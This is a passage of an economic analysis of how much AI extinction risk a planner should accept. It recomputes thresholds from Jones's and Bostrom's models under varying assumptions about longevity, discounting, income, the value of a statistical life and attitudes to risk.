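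Under the stopping rule, a small reduction in other dangers can affect the decision as much as the choice between the two best-supported values of v. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, that each year of using the AI permanently cuts this risk by a tenth, and that the discount rate is 2%. The first year of use then makes the discounted future about 0.5% more valuable, which offsets roughly a quarter of a 2% yearly risk from the AI. The value of v at which the planner refuses to use the AI rises from 5 to about 6.6, so at v = 6 she would use it instead of refusing.

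Population growth would also offset the risk. If the AI makes the population grow by a fraction n each year while it runs, Houlden shows that the planner should replace the yearly extinction risk δ with δ − n. With a 2% yearly risk, 1% population growth, v = 6 and logarithmic utility, she would run the AI for 40 years instead of not running it at all, at a total extinction risk of 55%. If n is at least as large as δ, she never has a reason to stop, because she counts the additional people as fully offsetting the risk to everyone already alive.

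## When AI also lengthens lives

All the thresholds so far are for an AI that makes people richer but doesn't change their death rate. Jones argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would surely also produce medical advances, such as cures for cancer and heart disease. When he includes them, the threshold rises steeply and barely depends on v, the value of being alive.

In his second model, he lets the AI cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Everything else, including v = 6, stays the same.

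| γ | 10% growth, death rate 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Jump to infinite consumption, death rate 1% | Jump, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, longer lives raise the threshold for 10% growth about sixfold, while replacing that growth with infinite consumption adds only another 1.4 percentage points. Curvature also matters much less. Raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the threshold by less than a tenth when AI lengthens lives, compared with more than half when it doesn't.

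The effective discount rate, D, depends on the death rate and falls from 2% to 1.5% if people survive the arrival of the AI. With γ = 2, total wellbeing without AI is still 325. With AI it is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, compared with 341.7 if lives stay the same length. The threshold is 1 − 325/458, or 29.0%.

### Why v nearly drops out

Suppose there is no growth or discounting, and AI would double a person's remaining life from 100 years to 200. If each year is worth 6 units, she has 600 units without AI and 1,200 with it, so she should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. If each year is worth 3 units, the totals are 300 and 600, and the limit is still 50%. The value of a year multiplies both totals, so it cancels out.

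The gain from extra consumption, by contrast, doesn't depend on how much a year of life is worth, so v doesn't cancel. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how many years people live. In his first model, where the AI carries a yearly extinction risk, a person's chance of surviving depends only on the sum of that risk and her ordinary risk of death. An AI that adds 0.5 percentage points to the extinction risk and takes 0.5 off her ordinary risk leaves her just as likely to be alive in thirty years.

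Recomputing his second model for 10% growth gives these thresholds for the usual values of v.

| v | γ = 2, death rate 1% | γ = 2, death rate 0.5% | γ = 3, death rate 1% | γ = 3, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% | 34.7% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 32.2% | 3.5% | 27.9% |
| 4.5 | 6.3% | 30.2% | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 27.6% | 1.2% | 25.9% |

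With γ = 2, raising v from 2 to 10 now lowers the threshold by a factor of only 1.26, instead of 3.8. The two best-supported values of v, 4.5 and 6, give thresholds about one percentage point apart.

### The floor

However large v becomes, the threshold does not fall below 25%. When a year of life is worth a great deal, the benefits of getting richer are negligible beside it, and total wellbeing is close to v/D. Writing D₀ for the effective discount rate without AI and D₁ for the rate with it, the threshold approaches

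1 − (v/D₀)/(v/D₁) = 1 − D₁/D₀

The two rates differ only because the death rate falls, from m₀ to m₁, so the floor is

F = (m₀ − m₁)/D₀

With Jones's numbers, F is 0.5/2, or 25%. For the jump to infinite consumption, the floor and the earlier threshold combine exactly:

δ* = F + (1 − F) × (threshold without longer lives)

With v = 6 and γ = 2, this is 25% + 75% × 7.1%, or 30.4%, as in Jones's table. The value of being alive affects only the second term. For 10% growth and γ = 2, the rule is approximate but comes within one percentage point at all five values of v.

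Even a modest improvement in health matters. If AI lowered the death rate from 1% to 0.9%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 111 years, the floor would be 0.1/2, or 5%. That alone is about as high as Jones's threshold of 4.9% for an AI that makes people richer without improving their health. With 10% growth and γ = 2, the thresholds would be 16.4%, 13.4%, 11.1%, 9.7% and 8.0% for v of 2, 3, 4.5, 6 and 10. The highest is still about twice the lowest, so v becomes unimportant only if the gain in life expectancy is large.

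### Patience, births and future people

When lives stayed the same length and γ was above 1, a more patient planner accepted less risk. But patience also lowers D₀, which raises the floor F. Halving the death rate gives a floor of 12.5% if D₀ is 4%, and 50% if D₀ is 1%. In Jones's test with a D₀ of 0.55%, halving the death rate raised the jump's threshold from 3.1% to 91.2% with γ = 2, and from 0.9% to 91.0% with γ = 3. The 91.2% threshold varies by only half a percentage point across the five values of v.

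He chose 0.55% because it makes the rate with AI 0.05%, just above zero. At a D₀ of 0.5%, the rate with AI would be zero, total wellbeing with AI would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The result is somewhat suspect because 1.5 percentage points of discounting change it from 25% to 100%.

Population growth is the most doubtful part of the calculation. Jones's planner values a year of life equally whether the person is 30 or 150, so a lower death rate benefits her only by increasing the number of people alive. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the lower death rate makes the population grow 0.5 percentage points a year faster forever. After a century, the population is 65% larger than it would otherwise have been.

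Jones anticipates this objection and offers a second example, without discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year and everyone lives for a fixed time. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. The example shows that population growth need not be permanent, but the result still depends on the extra people.

We can see how much they matter by varying what happens to births. Jones gives only the difference between time preference and the birth rate, 1%, so we assume that time preference is 2% and the birth rate is 1%, which keeps the population constant without AI. The thresholds below use γ = 2, 10% growth with AI and a halved death rate.

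| Assumption | Floor | δ* if v = 2 | δ* if v = 6 | δ* if v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rate stays at 1% of the population | 25% | 34.7% | 29.0% | 27.6% |
| Same number of births each year | 16.7% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Births fall so that the population stays constant | 0% | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Only people alive today count | 16.7% | 28.6% | 21.6% | 19.8% |

If the number of births stays the same, it makes little difference whether the planner counts future people. Each person, living or unborn, gains years in the same proportion, so adding generations changes the total but not the ratio.

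However, births might fall enough to keep the population constant, if the Earth or people's wishes limited its size. The floor would then disappear and v would matter as much as before. Fewer people would each live longer, which Jones's planner wouldn't count as a benefit because she counts only the total number of years lived. She would still lose everything in an extinction. A planner who cares about people alive today would count their extra years as a gain whatever happened to the birth rate.

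One could reasonably reply that a welfare function is a bad one if it counts a death as no loss as long as someone else is born, and that it would be equally bad at valuing ordinary medicine. But this reply supports a planner who gives special weight to existing people, which is a substantial ethical commitment when the gamble risks extinction.

The floor also assumes that the death rate halves as soon as the AI arrives and would never have fallen without it. Jones's floor of 25% would drop to 18% if the improvement took 20 years to arrive, and to 11% if it took 50 years. If medicine would have lowered the death rate to 0.8% without AI, only the remaining 0.3 percentage points would count, and the floor would be 0.3/1.8, or 17%.

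### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and initially does not discount the future. He compares launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, with never launching it. He likens the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so never launching superintelligence isn't safe either.

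Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

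(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%.

The general condition allows life to get better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If quality doesn't change, this is the floor in Jones's model for a planner who counts only existing people and has no time preference, because D₀ then equals m₀. The value of being alive does not appear, for the same reason as before. Bostrom doesn't need the VSL because he compares years of life with other years of life.

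| Life expectancy after launch | q₁/q₀ = 1 | q₁/q₀ = 2 | q₁/q₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row describes a world where superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because aging proves intractable. The quality ratio matters a great deal there, and Bostrom chooses its values without evidence about how much better life could be. The equivalent in the economic models is the ceiling ratio R. With γ = 2, R falls from 1.5 at v = 2 to 1.1 at v = 10, so a ratio of 10 is far higher than those models allow. Using R in place of q₁/q₀, 20 more years would justify a risk of 56% if v is 2, 43% if v is 6 and 39% if v is 10.

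The paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but Bostrom has since explained that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy at any lower risk. It leaves out much that matters, including how the benefits are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much to her as her fortieth. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

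### Discounting, caution and the option to wait

Bostrom's later models add some of what the first one omits. With a discount rate ρ, the condition for launching now, if the only alternative is never, becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × (m₁ + ρ))/(q₁ × (m₀ + ρ))

At a 3% discount rate and equal quality, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. It is 61% at a 1.5% discount rate and 32% at 5%. These figures agree with his tables, which cover seven levels of risk. At a 3% discount rate, if safety never improves, his planner launches at a 20% risk but never at a 50% risk.

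Bostrom also allows for people caring less about each additional year. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although a person who only counted years would be indifferent. He uses a utility function from health economics in which a life's value is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling that length makes the life 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death in exchange. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, using this function lowers the highest acceptable risk from 72% to 61%.

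The option to wait lowers it much further. Suppose researchers reduce the risk by 10% of its current level each year. Bostrom's formula for the highest risk at which the planner should launch immediately is then the limit above multiplied by

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, 10.5% here. Waiting costs her years of life through deaths and discounting, but it also makes the launch safer. With no discounting and equal quality, the limit drops from 97% to 19%.

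The next table combines his formulas with the ceiling ratios implied by v, again with γ = 2, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch.

| v | No discounting, now or never | 3% discounting, now or never | 3% discounting and utility with power 0.74, now or never | 3% discounting, risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.1% | 62.8% | 51.9% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 58.1% | 47.5% | 19.9% |
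| 4.5 | 97.7% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 52.1% | 42.0% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 49.2% | 39.4% | 16.9% |

In every column, v has little effect on the limit, but the different assumptions between columns move it from nearly 100% to below 20%. If safety work halved the risk every year, the limit in the last column would be about 4% at every value of v.

The resulting delays are mostly short. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a planner who starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year waits 9.4 years if she doesn't discount the future and 11.3 years if she discounts it at 3%. If life after launch is also twice as good, she waits 6.7 years. Adding the power of 0.74 lengthens the wait to 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20.6%. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that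 point and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### How much longer would people live?

Bostrom has said he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the argument. The choice affects the undiscounted limit much more than the discounted one. The table assumes 40 years of life without superintelligence, the same quality of life either way, and no option to wait.

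| Life expectancy after launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% |
| 200 years | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

Someone who thinks 1,400 years is absurd but 200 is possible would therefore lower the discounted limit by only eight percentage points. Doubts about whether people would get the treatments in time would lower it more. Bostrom expects medical advances from AI systems short of superintelligence to take a long time to reduce deaths worldwide, because treatments must go through clinical trials and be supplied to everyone. If a similar delay after a launch held rejuvenation back by 20 years, the limit at 3% discounting would fall from 44% to 21%. The undiscounted limit would still be 95%.

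The model also assumes that everybody gets the treatments, which critics doubt. If only a tenth of people got them, average life expectancy after launch would be 176 years, and the limit would be 77% without discounting and about 7% with 3% discounting. Without discounting, a few people's extra centuries compensate for everybody else's risk of dying now, and the other nine-tenths would be unlikely to find that argument persuasive.

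The acceptable risk also differs between the young and the old, which averages hide. At a 3% discount rate, an immediate launch raises life expectancy for a person with 10 years left if the risk is below 76%, and for a person with 60 years left if it is below 34%. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. They might still prefer a later one for the sake of their grandchildren.

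Ordinary medicine or narrower AI systems might also lengthen lives. If they could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the limit on acceptable risk at 3% discounting would fall from 44% to 28%. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before launch. In one scenario, with superintelligence already available and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at 3% discounting, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. He treats such breakthroughs as a variation on the main model and does not estimate their probability. Critics consider that a serious omission, since a good chance of slowing aging by safer means would weaken the case for taking the risk at all.

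Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk worth accepting. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of extinction could also be read as the share of people expected to die. Taken literally, his first model would then endorse killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% very long lives, which almost nobody would defend. Bostrom replies that a lottery to kill people may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Others object that such calculations ignore people's preferences and whether they consent to the risk.

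Finally, some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but a person who lives much longer gains little. He thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

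That is good evidence that old people value one more year of life, but weak evidence about how much they would value the thousandth. On a strict full-cup view, most of the gain from superintelligence would have to come from better years within an ordinary lifespan. The limit would then fall most of the way back to the limit for unlimited wealth alone, which with γ = 2 is 33% if v is 2 and 9% if v is 10.

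## Poorer people, richer people and a planner for the whole world

Jones sets v at 6 for an American who consumes about $40,000 a year, but extinction would also kill billions of people who consume far less. In his model, a poorer person has more to gain from becoming richer and a less valuable life to lose, so she should accept a higher extinction risk if she considers only her own interests.

### One utility function for everyone

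Suppose everyone in the world has the utility function that fits the average American when γ = 2, which is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Here c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the US average. If AI would bring everyone to the ceiling of 7, the simple formula gives each person's threshold:

δ* = 1 − u(c)/7 = 1/(7c)

The threshold is 57% for someone who consumes a quarter of the US average, 29% at half, 14% at the average, 7% at twice and 4% at four times. If v is the value of being alive at the US average and c is a person's consumption as a multiple of that average, the threshold is 1/((1 + v)c).

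| v at the US average | A quarter of average consumption | Half | Average | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 100% | 67% | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 4.5 | 73% | 36% | 18% | 9% | 5% |
| 6 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 | 36% | 18% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

Income affects the threshold more than v does here. Raising consumption from a quarter of the average to four times the average divides the threshold by 16, while raising v from 2 to 10 divides it by 3.7.

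Jones recognizes this pattern but gives no thresholds by income. He writes that people in the poorest countries and low-income people in the United States would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, while rich or very risk-averse people would be much less willing. In the SIEPR article he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Their wealth alone would make them more cautious, so they would tolerate more risk only if their γ were lower. With γ = 1.5, someone at four times average consumption would accept a 12.5% risk, almost as much as the average American accepts with γ = 2.

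The shared function gives absurd results for very poor people. With v = 6, flow utility reaches zero at a seventh of average US consumption, which is $5,700 a year if the average is $40,000 and $8,000 if it is $56,000. The formula implies that anyone who consumes less would be better off dead and would accept extinction even if AI brought them no benefit.

Billions of people live on less than that. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) estimated the VSL for 182 countries by scaling a US value of $13.4 million in proportion to income per person, adjusted for differences in prices. Their results imply that average income is 77% of the US level in high-income countries, 28% in upper-middle-income countries, 12% in lower-middle-income countries and 3% in low-income countries. If consumption is proportional to income, the average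 person in the last two groups has negative utility.

### What people in poorer countries pay for safety

Data on the VSL in poorer countries can test the shared function. If the income elasticity of the VSL is 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, so v is the same in every country. If the elasticity is above 1, v is lower in poorer countries. The shared function with γ = 2 predicts an elasticity of about 2.2 at the US average and 3.3 at a quarter of it.

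Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for studies from the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. Only 26 studies, from 15 countries, met their criteria. Nine were wage studies, and 17 used surveys. None came from a country that was still low-income.

The studies have serious weaknesses. People should pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but only ten of the 18 surveys tested whether they did, and only six of those found a significant difference. Some samples were also much richer or poorer than the country as a whole, with average incomes ranging from 29% to 290% of national income per person.

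Robinson and colleagues discarded 12 estimates because the VSL was implausibly high or low relative to income. Most of the remaining 15 were between 40 and 107 times income per person, compared with about 160 times in the United States. If the US figure corresponds to a v of 6, and people elsewhere have as many years left and consume the same share of their income, that range implies a v between 1.5 and 4. The estimates imply an average income elasticity of 1.5 for the VSL, so v would be about 3 in a country with a quarter of US income. The shared function predicts a v of 0.75 for that country.

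The researchers' lower cutoff, 20 times income, also corresponds to a v of exactly 0.75. They chose it because people should value their lives at more than their future income. With this cutoff, their results could not have supported the shared function for countries so poor that it gives a v below 0.75, whatever the studies found.

Larger reviews find lower elasticities, which would keep v closer to the American value:

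- Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used wage studies and found an elasticity just above 1 outside the United States, and 0.5 to 0.7 within it.
- Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys and found about 1 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones.
- The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, part of a 2025 review by an organization of mostly rich countries, found about 1.0 to 1.1 across 49 countries. Its estimates for low- and middle-income countries alone ranged from 1.16 to 2.14.

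The full review, the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, puts the average VSL in low- and middle-income countries at about $1 million, or 12% of its US figure of $8.5 million. The shared function predicts a VSL of about 3% of the US figure for a country with a quarter of US consumption, and average consumption in low- and middle-income countries is lower than that.

These reviews still include little data from the poorest countries. One exception is *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, which studies how travelers choose between a ferry, a helicopter, a hovercraft and a water taxi to cross the water between Sierra Leone's capital and its international airport. The options differed in price and danger. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travelers and $924,000 for others. Under the shared function, that gap would mean the non-Africans consumed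 less than a fifth more than the Africans, which seems unlikely. But people who fly are not representative of Sierra Leoneans.

The shared function gets more support from studies that follow one country as it grows richer. The OECD chapter cites elasticities of 1.5 to 2.0 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, and 3 for surveys in China in 2005 and 2016. But people may have come to care more about safety for reasons other than higher income. In a Taiwanese study, estimates of 2 to 5 fell below 1 once the researchers allowed for workers choosing their own jobs. A Czech comparison over five years gave an estimate of 0.77.

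Poorer people probably have a lower v, but the difference is much smaller than the shared function predicts when γ is 2. An elasticity between 1 and 1.5 implies a v of 3 to 6 at a quarter of US income. If v is 6 everywhere and γ is 2, people in every country have the same threshold of 14%, because the gain and the loss are each the same multiple of consumption for a poor person as for a rich one.

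### How γ changes the gap between rich and poor

A shared utility function fits the cross-country evidence better if γ is close to 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and a v of 6 at average US consumption, v is 4.6 at a quarter of that consumption, and the elasticity is about 1.2. Utility is then negative only for people who consume less than about $140 a year.

The next table keeps v at 6 for the average American and again assumes that everyone reaches the ceiling.

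| γ | A quarter of average consumption | Average | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 72% | 62.5% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 57% | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | over 100% | 8% | 0.5% |

Poorer people accept more risk than richer people in every row. The poorest person's threshold is 1.3 times the richest person's with γ = 1.1 and 16 times with γ = 2. Poorer people also accept more risk for a finite gain under logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling. If AI multiplied each person's consumption by 55, the threshold would be 46% for someone who consumes a quarter of the average, 40% at the average and 35% at four times the average.

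The order can reverse if γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5 and the same 55-fold increase, someone at a quarter of average consumption would accept a 56% risk and someone at four times the average would accept 76%. The low elasticities within rich countries suggest a γ of this size. Poorer people accept more risk under any shared function with a γ of 1 or more, but it is less certain that middle-class Americans would accept more risk than rich ones.

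### Counting everyone equally

A planner for the whole world adds up everyone's utility. If everyone reaches the ceiling, she is indifferent when

(1 − δ*) × ū = average of u(c)

Dividing by ū and rearranging gives

δ* = average of (1 − u(c)/ū)

The term in brackets is each person's own threshold, so the planner's threshold is the average across the population. Suppose the population is five people who consume a quarter, half, one, two and four times the US average. With γ = 2 and v = 6 at the US average, the planner's threshold is 22%, compared with 14% for the average American. The poorer people raise the average more than the richer people lower it, because a threshold can't fall below zero and the richest person's is already 4%.

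The real world is much poorer than this example. Roughly 8% of people live in low-income countries, 39% in lower-middle-income, 35% in upper-middle-income and 18% in high-income countries. Applying the shared function to each group's average income gives a world threshold of 112%, so the planner would choose extinction even if AI brought no benefits. This is a reason to reject the function for very poor people, and it means the American threshold can't be extended to the world by assuming everyone has American preferences.

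An alternative is to give each country its own intercept, to match its own v. The planner then needs a way to compare people across countries. The table assumes that the best possible life is equally good for everyone, that γ is 2 and that everyone reaches the ceiling. Its last column uses Robinson and colleagues' elasticity of 1.5.

| v in the United States | World threshold if v is the same everywhere | World threshold if v falls with income |
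|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 53% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% |
| 4.5 | 18% | 34% |
| 6 | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

If v is lower for poorer people in this way, a planner who counts everyone equally would accept nearly twice as much risk as one who considers only Americans, at the best-supported American values of v (4.5 and 6). If v is the same everywhere, both planners would accept the same risk.

### Adding up money instead

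Governments usually compare costs and benefits in money, which gives rich people more weight. In the five-person world with γ = 2, unlimited wealth gives the poorest person 4 units of utility a year and the richest 0.25. Measured in money, each person's gain equals one year of their own consumption, so the richest person's gain is 16 times the poorest person's.

The loss from extinction is even more unequal when measured in money, because richer people also have a higher v. For each year of life, the five people would together gain 7.75 years of average US consumption and lose 141. The threshold is 7.75/(7.75 + 141), or about 5%, instead of 22%. The richest person's life accounts for 108 of the 141, so her caution largely determines the threshold.

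Pega and colleagues estimate an average VSL of $0.36 million in low-income countries, so an analyst who added up dollar values would count one American death the same as about 37 deaths there. They recommend also reporting how costs and benefits are divided between richer and poorer people. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* also uses a different value for each country by default, but allows a single value in some cases, such as policies shared by the European Union.

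Replacing each person's VSL with the world average would not change the extinction risk the planner accepts. Everyone dies in an extinction, so the total loss would stay the same, and she would still measure the gains in money. The threshold in the five-person world would therefore still be 5%. To count people equally, she has to give more weight to a poor person's extra dollar.

### If the gains don't reach the poor

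The high thresholds for poor people assume that AI would make them rich. Past growth gives reason to doubt this, since it has left the least developed countries far behind the United States. A person who gains nothing from AI should accept no risk of extinction for her own sake, however poor she is.

In the five-person world, three-quarters of the planner's gain comes from the two poorest people. If AI brought the other three to the ceiling and left these two where they are, the planner's threshold would fall from 22% to 6%. Doubling the consumption of the two poorest, with no gain for anyone else, would justify a 10% risk.

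The same is true of the whole world. If only people in high-income countries reach the ceiling, and v falls with income as in the last table, the planner's threshold drops from 28% to 4% when v = 6 in the United States, and from 53% to 12% when v = 2. So who gets the gains matters more to this planner than whether v is 2 or 10.

Poorer countries might also catch up without AI. Under a middle-of-the-road economic scenario, Pega and colleagues project that the VSL, and therefore income, will grow by about 2.7% a year in low-income countries and 1.1% in high-income countries until 2100. In Jones's second model, where ordinary growth lowers the threshold, these rates give thresholds of 6% for low-income countries and 9% for high-income ones if v is 6 everywhere, γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption. People in poor countries would then accept less risk than people in rich ones, because their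 incomes would grow faster without AI.

Redistribution could also help the poor without AI. If the five people shared their consumption equally, each would have 1.55 times the US average, and the planner would already get 58% of the gain that universal abundance could bring. She would then accept an extinction risk of up to 9% to get the rest.

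## Carrying a value measured on small risks over to extinction

Workers in wage studies typically face a yearly risk of death of around 1 in 10,000. Most of the extinction risk thresholds calculated from their pay range from 1% to 30% or more, which is a hundred to several thousand times larger. Economists extrapolate from the small risks to the large ones by assuming that people maximize expected utility. If people value large risks differently, the same wage data could imply a much higher or lower threshold.

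### Why expected utility allows the step

In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. With death at zero, a person who faces a risk of death p and consumes c has an expected utility of (1 − p) × u(c). If the risk rises slightly, the extra consumption that would leave her equally well off, per unit of risk, is

u(c) / [(1 − p) × u′(c)]

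When p is 1 in 10,000, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so u(c)/u′(c), which is v times a worker's consumption, can be estimated from wage data. Because u(c) does not depend on p, a risk a thousand times larger lowers her expected utility by a thousand times as much, and the planner needs only the ratio of u(c) to the utility ceiling to find the threshold.

The money equivalent doesn't scale up the same way. The table is for a person with v = 6, γ = 2 and consumption of $56,000 who faces a single immediate risk of death. It shows how much she would give up each year for the rest of her life to remove that risk, and how much extra she would need each year to accept it. The last column multiplies the risk by v and her consumption, as a simple VSL calculation does.

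| Risk of death | Would pay to remove it | Would need to accept it | Simple VSL calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $34 | $34 | $34 |
| 1% | $3,170 | $3,610 | $3,360 |
| 10% | $21,000 | $112,000 | $33,600 |
| 14% | $25,600 | $2.35 million | $47,000 |
| 20% | $30,500 | No amount is enough | $67,200 |
| 100% | $48,000 | No amount is enough | $336,000 |

All three amounts agree for the risks that workers face, but they differ widely at a 10% risk. The amount she would need becomes infinite at 14.3%, which is the threshold from the simple formula. So the formula already accounts for each extra dollar being worth less as the sums grow, but not for people whose dislike of a risk isn't proportional to its probability. For them, the v from wage studies reflects both how good life is and how they react to tiny risks.

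### Life at gunpoint

*Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2022) estimates what a person would pay to avoid certain, immediate death, as if a robber were threatening her. This gunpoint value is $251,000, about a twentieth of the $4.98 million VSL from the same model. It is close to the paper's $300,000 estimate of a person's human capital, which is the present value of her future earnings minus the cost of maintaining her ability to earn.

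In the working paper that preceded the article, Hugonnier and colleagues (2018) explain why the gap is so large. Each payment leaves a person poorer and makes the next dollar harder to give up, so the total she would pay rises more and more slowly as the risk increases. In their model, the VSL equals the gunpoint value divided by the share of an extra dollar of wealth that she would spend. That share was 5.36% in the working paper, so the VSL was 18.7 times the gunpoint value.

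The gunpoint value of $251,000 doesn't show that the VSL exaggerates the value of life twentyfold, because it is limited by what a person can afford. Someone with a happy life and little money has a low gunpoint value. Using $251,000 in place of the VSL would make v about 0.11 and raise the threshold to 90% with γ = 2. But the AI gamble offers people wealth in return for a risk, as in the third column of the table, and doesn't require them to pay for their lives, so the gunpoint value leaves the threshold unchanged. It does limit what people can pay for safety. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 20% risk of death would be worth $2 million per person, which few people have.

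Hugonnier and colleagues consider the VSL appropriate for small risks spread over many people, and the gunpoint value better suited to lawsuits over deaths and decisions about terminal care. They also describe what John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser call the "dead-anyway" effect, which works in the opposite direction. A person who will probably die soon has less use for money, so she may pay more to reduce a large risk than a small one.

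Illness may work in a similar way. Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (*Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, 2018) calculate that severe illness can raise the VSL significantly, and that treatment can be worth up to five times as much as prevention that lengthens life equally. If v rose fivefold whenever people faced a serious danger, the threshold would fall from 14% to 3%. But a sick person may be willing to pay more only because she cares less about money, in which case her life has not become more valuable and the threshold stays at 14%.

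### Separating risk from time

In the standard model, a single parameter, γ, covers attitudes to both risk and uneven consumption over time. Cordoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity*, criticize this model for implying that poor people would value their lives at less than the income they would lose by dying, or even negatively. They use the Epstein-Zin-Weil model, which has a separate parameter for each attitude.

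In the simplest version of such a model, facing a risk of death δ is as bad as having consumption multiplied by (1 − δ)^(1/(1−α)) for life, where α is aversion to the risk of death and lies between 0 and 1. For a small risk, this means giving up a fraction δ/(1−α) of consumption, so v = 1/(1−α). If v is 6, α is 5/6. This model has no intercept for v to determine, and a person's attitude to uneven consumption over time can take any value.

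If AI immediately multiplies everyone's consumption by k, the planner is indifferent when (1 − δ*)^v × k = 1, so

δ* = 1 − k^(−1/v)

The table compares this with Jones's utility function for a 55-fold increase in consumption.

| v | Jones's function, γ = 2 | Separate attitudes to risk and time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 87% |
| 3 | 25% | 74% |
| 4.5 | 18% | 59% |
| 6 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% |

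The threshold rises steeply, and for unlimited wealth it reaches 100%. Separating the two attitudes only partly explains this, because wellbeing in this version also grows in proportion to consumption, without a ceiling. Jones's own function gives the same thresholds if γ is 5/6 and the intercept is zero. The separation allows this attitude to death to be combined with a strong dislike of uneven consumption over time. Anyone who finds it absurd to risk almost certain extinction for unlimited wealth will also reject this version.

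The approach in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (Cordoba and Ripoll, 2017) also makes the value of a small gain in survival depend on how likely a person already is to survive. With v = 6, a 10% risk of death is as bad as losing 47% of consumption, but raising the risk from 10% to 20% adds only 27 percentage points to that loss. A VSL measured among people who are almost sure to survive the year would then overstate how much each further percentage point of risk harms them.

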